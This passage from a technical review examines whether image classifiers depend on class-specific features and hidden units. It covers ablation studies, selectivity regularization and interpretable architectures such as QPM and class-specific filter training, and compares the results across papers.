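| Wong and colleagues, limited to five | 5 | 1,627 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 50 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

With the original features, a limit of five per class lowered ImageNet accuracy by 18 percentage points. Retraining the features reduced the drop to 1.9 points in QPM and 0.8 in CHiQPM. Five features can therefore be enough for an ImageNet class, but only in a network that has learned features for that purpose. CHiQPM's improvement over QPM can't all be attributed to making similar classes share features, because CHiQPM also changes the training loss and replaces negative feature values with zero.

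### Why few features per class does not mean one feature for one class

QPM assigns five of its 50 features to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the average feature serves 100 classes. There are more than two million ways to choose five features out of 50, which is enough for each class to have its own combination. A few features can therefore identify a class even if none of them belongs to that class alone.

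QPM represents the Rottweiler and the Doberman with four shared features and one that differs, which responds to the head. When a photograph of a Doberman did not show the head, the network labelled it a Rottweiler.

Limiting the number of features per class does not by itself make classes share features. PIP-Net, another network designed to be interpretable, uses about 12 features for each of the 200 bird species but has 731 features in total. Some of its features have 99% of their activation on a single class. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that a network needs fewer features than classes to prevent such class-specific features.

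They also measured how much of a feature's total activation comes from the class that activates it most. For the bird species, the average was 24.4% in PIP-Net, 3.0% in QPM and 2.0% in an ordinary ResNet-50. For ImageNet, it was 0.9% in QPM and 0.6% in the ordinary network, where an even spread over all classes would give 0.1%. The ordinary network's features respond more to some classes than to others, but almost all of a feature's activation comes from images outside its top class.

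QPM's designers intended each feature to represent one concept that its classes share, such as a type of head. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) report that features often represent several. For each feature, they clustered training images of its assigned classes by which parts of the earlier layers were active, and counted each separate cluster as a different concept. The average feature had 4.93 concepts on ImageNet and 2.58 on the bird species.

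The exact numbers depend on the method, and other versions of the procedure found between 2.4 and 6.9 concepts per feature for the birds. But a test with a known answer supports the general finding. The researchers trained QPM on the birds and cars together, and the model used many features for both bird and car classes. The clusters separated the birds from the cars perfectly. The procedure did this using the class labels, but without information about which classes were birds and which were cars.

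A classifier can express uncertainty by listing several possible labels, with a guarantee that the list contains the right one in a chosen share of cases. For an 88% guarantee on ImageNet, splitting the features also cut these lists to 66% of their previous length. Before the split, when a feature responded to one of its concepts, it also raised the scores of classes that shared only its other concepts.

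## Whether recognition depends on class-specific hidden units

Removing one class-selective hidden unit from a trained network usually has little effect on overall accuracy, but it can badly damage recognition of a few classes. Networks can also learn to classify images about as well with units that are much less selective. A trained network may therefore rely on selective units even though a differently trained network would not need them. Most of the evidence comes from convolutional layers, but the few tests on hidden fully connected layers have given broadly similar results.

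### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether the most class-selective units are also the most important to a network's performance. They set one unit's activation to zero for every image and measured how much the loss on test images rose. They compared this increase with the unit's class selectivity index, which contrasts its average response to the class that activates it most with its average response to all the others.

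The first network had two fully connected hidden layers and recognized handwritten digits. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did almost no damage. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage.

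The second figure is harder to interpret because selectivity rises from early layers to late ones, while removing a unit does more damage in early layers. Pooling the layers could therefore produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, they found most of the negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. The later layers of a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet also showed none.

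The selectivity index could miss important units because it gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues repeated the tests with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, whichever classes it helps to separate, and found similar results. The amount of damage depends on the replacement value, since fixing activations at their average did more damage on CIFAR-10 than setting them to zero.

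Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, lowered the units' selectivity and made networks less sensitive to removing units. Networks that memorized randomly shuffled labels were more sensitive to removing units than networks trained on correct labels. This evidence is indirect, because batch normalization changes much more than selectivity.

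### How an average hides damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test but measured accuracy separately for each class. In one network, an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, they removed a conv5 unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

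The test had 200 photographs of each scene, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies:

overall loss = (sum of the losses in all classes) / 365.

A loss of 23 points for youth hostels lowers the average by 0.063 points, and a loss of 15 points for bedrooms lowers it by 0.041. Together, the two classes account for about 0.10 of the 0.2-point drop, although rounding in the published accuracies makes that share uncertain. Even a class that fell from 100% to zero would lower the average by only 0.27 points. Some classes also gain slightly when a unit is missing, which offsets some of the losses in the average.

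The bed unit was not unusual, since for more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one scene class by more than 10 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. But with 365 classes, the worst drop in any one class may look large after almost any disturbance, because some classes will have many borderline photographs.

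For comparison, Zhou and colleagues mixed all the units of a layer with a random rotation, set one of the mixtures to zero and rotated the result back. Without the zeroing, this leaves the network's answers unchanged. Removing a real unit harmed recognition of the worst-affected class more than removing a random mixture did, in both AlexNet's conv5 and the last group of convolutional layers in a ResNet-18. Information about particular classes is therefore partly concentrated in single units.

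Removing a more selective unit also reduced accuracy more for the class it affected most. Zhou and colleagues call this a negative correlation, evidently because their plots show losses of accuracy as negative numbers. But removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Both results can be true because a unit that matters to only three scenes can't change the average over 365 scenes much, while a unit that helps a little with every scene can.

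A unit's selectivity only roughly predicts which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for every class. They trained it on conv5 units from three copies of the network and tested it on units from two other copies. It was right for 38% of the units, far better than chance with 365 classes.

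How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. When Zhou and colleagues trained a version of the network with a random half of the conv5 units switched off at each step, the worst class losses became much smaller, and accuracy fell by 2 points. The network had spread its information about each scene over more units.

### Removing a group of units

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. The researchers appear to have chosen the units and measured the drop in accuracy on the same photographs, which would exaggerate the effect somewhat.

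In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking units on the training photographs and measuring the drop in accuracy on other photographs. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene and removed units from its last convolutional layer, which has 512. For each scene, they tested how well the network could tell it from all the others, where chance accuracy is 50%. The table shows the results for ski resorts, as percentages.

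| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| Four most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| All except those 20 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

If the network almost never mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a score of 81.4% means it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. Removing 20 of the 512 units therefore nearly eliminates the network's ability to recognize ski resorts.

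However, the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, not to ski resorts as such. Removing the 20 units lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Ski resorts can account for at most 0.27 points of that, so the removal must have lowered accuracy on other scenes too.

The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its score to 53.0% on average. The 512 units could form separate groups of 20 for only 25 of the 365 scenes, so the average unit must belong to about 14 groups. Bau and colleagues also found that the units important to the most classes were the ones that best matched concepts people would name. Recognizing a scene depends on a small group of units, but the most important units are typically shared by many scenes.

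### Tests on hidden fully connected layers

All the class-by-class results so far come from convolutional layers. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed each of the 4,096 units in fc6 and fc7, one at a time, from AlexNet and VGG-19. They measured the loss on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class. The table compares their correlations between selectivity and damage with those of Morcos and colleagues.

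| Network | Layers | Type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | both hidden layers | fully connected | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10 network | all layers together | convolutional | −0.428 |
| AlexNet | fc6 | fully connected | −0.43 |
| AlexNet | fc7 | fully connected | −0.09 |
| VGG-19 | fc6 | fully connected | −0.32 |
| VGG-19 | fc7 | fully connected | −0.10 |

Removing a less selective unit tended to do more damage in fc6, but selectivity was almost unrelated to damage in fc7, the layer that feeds the output units. Single units had tiny effects in both layers. Removing a typical unit from AlexNet raised the loss by 0.05% in fc6 and 0.06% in fc7.

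Deleting a selective unit usually did not improve performance, although the paper's full title says that it does. Kanda and colleagues called a unit selective if its index was above the layer's median, which makes 2,048 selective units in AlexNet's fc6. Removing the unit lowered the loss for 597 of these (29%), and for 621 (30%) in VGG-19.

For those 597 units, removal made the network worse at the unit's own class and better at the others. The improvement follows from how the researchers picked the units. They kept only units whose removal lowered the total loss, and one class makes up only a thousandth of the photographs, so the other classes had to improve on balance. Part of the reason they improved may be the units' many false alarms, which can push the scores for images of other classes in the wrong direction. The damage to the unit's own class is more informative, because the selection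 did not require it.

For each class, Kanda and colleagues used the five photographs that the network handled best, and losing one unit may matter less than usual on such easy images. Averaging over only five photographs also makes the selectivity index noisy. Even their example of a non-selective unit had an index of 0.71.

They then removed many units at once, leaving different proportions of selective and less selective ones. Over 50 trials, networks with a mixture of both were more accurate than those with only one kind. Selective units therefore seem to contribute something the others do not, although removing them one at a time gives little sign of it.

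### When other units can take over

Removing hidden units one at a time can make recognition of a class seem not to depend on them when it does. Suppose a network's zebra score leads the next class by 3, and two hidden units each add 2 to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 1, so the network still classifies the image as a zebra. Removing both reduces the lead to −1, so the classification changes.

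In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found this kind of redundancy even in a small network for handwritten digits, with fully connected hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. Removing certain pairs of units together did more damage than the total from removing each unit separately. For one pair, the network misread more than half of the sixes only when both units were missing. AlexNet's fc6 has about 200 times as many units as the layer they tested, so it has far more room for such redundancy.

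The small network could not fully compensate for the loss of some units. Removing one of them lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and made the network misclassify most ones, fours, sevens and nines. Removing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because the network misclassified ones. The second unit was easier to interpret because its removal affected mainly one class, but the first mattered more to overall accuracy.

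In larger networks, removing groups of units sometimes reverses the result of removing them one at a time. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite experiments by Amjad and colleagues in which single removals agreed with Morcos and colleagues' findings, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity was mildly helpful. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports a similar contrast in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random in three earlier groups of layers, but more damage in the last group. Single removals had shown no relationship between selectivity and damage in the later layers of such a network.

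*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) reports mixed results for a transformer trained on unlabeled sound recordings. The study identified class-specific units by how unevenly they activated across classes. Switching off 22 units shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy for those two emotions, while switching off 22 random units had smaller, scattered effects. In a music test, switching off 26 units shared by classical music and jazz mainly improved recognition of country and pop. The network had recognized classical music and jazz perfectly beforehand, so it may have had more evidence for those genres than it needed.

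Leavitt and Morcos propose a stronger test of whether single units matter. Researchers would remove a unit that is selective for some feature and check whether the damage is specific to images with that feature and proportional to the unit's selectivity. They would then compare this damage with the damage from removing a combination of units that represents the same feature. Zhou and colleagues' rotation test comes close to this, but it used random combinations, so it shows only that single units matter more than random combinations do.

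Removing units also can't show that a network could not have learned the task another way. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one convolutional layer of VGG-19, froze the layers above it and retrained the rest. After one pass through the training images, the share of photographs with the correct label among the network's five best guesses was within one percentage point of its original value. When they repeated the procedure until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, the share still recovered to within four points.

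Damage to large weights may be harder to repair. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted well how much damage removing it did, both overall and to its worst-hit class. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined individual weights instead of whole units. On CIFAR-10, only about a quarter of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% that most affected accuracy, while about a tenth would be expected by chance.

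Chen and colleagues then held groups of weights at zero and retrained the rest. Two ResNets could not recover from losing the largest 10% of weights. When they divided this group more finely, only removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% did lasting damage. These results are less certain for large networks, where removing a single weight changes accuracy by hardly more than noise. It is also unclear from these results whether the irreplaceable weights matter for one class or many.

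### Training networks to be less selective

Redundancy and retraining both limit what removal can prove, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead. They added a term to the usual loss:

loss = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *y*<sub>c</sub> log *p*<sub>c</sub> − α*S*.

The first part is cross-entropy. In the added term, *S* is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. The researchers choose α. A positive α favours selective units during training, because higher selectivity then lowers the loss, while a negative α discourages them.

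For example, if α is −1 and the average index is 0.35, the extra term adds 0.35 to the loss. Lowering the index to 0.22 reduces that term by 0.13, so the total loss falls as long as cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

The table shows what happened when Leavitt and Morcos discouraged class selectivity. They left out the output layer, because its units have to be class-selective for the network to classify anything. They trained 20 copies of each network at every setting. Tiny ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes.

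| Network and images | Fall in average selectivity | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about −2 |
| VGG-16 type, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 |
| VGG-16 type, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | about −1 |

On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% as the average selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22. On CIFAR-10, the index could be reduced nearly to zero with a loss of about two percentage points in accuracy. These networks evidently learn more selectivity than classification requires.

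Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell significantly even at the weakest setting and dropped to about 25% at the strongest. Silent units, which tend to have a high index, can't explain the drop, because most units were still active for at least 80% of images when accuracy had already clearly fallen.

These experiments show that a network can recognize objects well when its hidden units have much weaker preferences for single classes than training would normally give them. They don't directly settle whether fc6 and fc7 in AlexNet need selective units, because they changed only convolutional layers, and ResNets have no hidden fully connected layers.

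### Whether selectivity moved to combinations of units

A network could satisfy the extra term and still keep class information. It might spread a class over several units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them is. It might also raise a unit's activation by the same amount for every image, which lowers the index without making the classes harder to separate.

Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis to check whether the less selective networks had merely rearranged the usual features. The method finds the weighted sums of units in one network that best match weighted sums in another, and rotating the units or adding constants to them doesn't affect the comparison. If the features had only been rearranged, the less selective networks should have differed from ordinary networks by about as much as networks trained with the same setting differed from one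 another. They differed by more at every setting except the weakest one on Tiny ImageNet.

The researchers also searched each layer for the most selective weighted sums of units. The maximum selectivity fell as the pressure against selectivity increased, so the networks had not moved all their selectivity from single units to combinations.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed, even when single units had become much less selective. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output layer protects these layers. Some selectivity has to survive there anyway, because each output unit is a weighted sum of the last features and must score its own class higher than the others. Near the output, the networks therefore seem to have kept class information in combinations of units while making each unit less selective. The results are strong evidence that the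 networks don't need class-specific single units, but not that they can do without class information in the layer as a whole.

### Selectivity early in training

The effect of the pressure depends on when it is applied. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports an early peak in selectivity in ResNet-50 and tests whether that peak serves a purpose. The experiment applied Leavitt and Morcos's extra term to every group of layers except the last, with α at −20, a very strong setting.

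Networks under this pressure from the start ended up clearly less accurate than ordinary ones. Networks that trained normally for five passes before the pressure began were almost as accurate as ordinary ones, and even one normal pass was enough to prevent the loss of accuracy. Networks under pressure from the start could also recover if it stopped after the first few passes, but this took more than 20 further passes.

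In two of the three earlier groups of layers, removing the most selective units also did more damage in the first passes than in later ones, while the effect of removing random units hardly changed. Even in the first passes, removing random units from these groups did more damage than removing the most selective ones.

The researchers suggest that an untrained network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so every layer can learn crude features for particular classes and pass them on to the output. As evidence, they found that early and late layers represented images much more similarly in the first training passes than later on. If they are right, the selective units in the earlier layers of a finished network are left over from the start of training.

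The size of the penalty weakens the evidence for a critical period, because any penalty that large might disrupt early training, whether or not selectivity is useful in itself. With α at −20, an average index of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9, so the penalty could be almost as large as the main term at the start of training. With α at −1, applying the penalty from the beginning made little difference. Encouraging selectivity in the first few passes didn't help either.

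These results don't show that selectivity is unnecessary in the layers nearest the output. The researchers did not alter the last group of layers, and removing that group's most selective units remained especially damaging throughout training.

### Training filters to serve one class

Training can also make recognition depend on class-specific units. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this to the last convolutional layer in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* to make its filters easier to interpret. Their method uses a table of gates, with one number between 0 and 1 for each combination of class and filter. Each filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class.

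Training alternates between two kinds of pass:

1. In an ordinary pass, the network uses all its filters, and training lowers the usual loss.
2. In a gated pass, the network multiplies each filter's response by that filter's gate for the correct class. Training lowers the loss and also penalizes the sum of the gates, so most gates close.

In gated passes, the network classifies each image using only the few filters whose gates are open for its class. Those filters come to respond to the class, and the others become unnecessary for recognizing it. Similar classes may share a filter. The trained network runs without the gates, since using them would require knowing the correct label in advance. The table shows the percentage of images labelled correctly.

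| Images | Classes | Filters in the last layer | Ordinary training | Class-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| Animals from PASCAL VOC | 6 | 2,048 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 69.8 | 67.8 |

Liang and colleagues describe their networks' accuracy as comparable to that of ordinarily trained networks or slightly better. This is fair for the two small datasets, but on ImageNet the method lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. ImageNet was also the only case with fewer filters than classes, so classes had to share filters. However, the three experiments used different networks, so the shortage of filters may not fully explain the drop.

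When Liang and colleagues removed the filters with open gates for "plane" from the CIFAR-10 network, it could no longer recognize planes, as the popular account would predict. An ordinary network could still recognize planes after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to them. That is about six filters, roughly as many as each class tended to have to itself in the class-specific networks.

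These results seem to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that encouraging selectivity is harmful. Leavitt and Morcos usually applied their pressure to every convolutional layer, while Liang and colleagues changed only the last. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because Leavitt and Morcos saw similar harm when they limited the pressure to the last three layers. Another difference is that the selectivity index rises when a unit's average responses to other classes shrink, even if accuracy depends on those responses, whereas the gates allow a filter to serve several classes whenever that improves accuracy.
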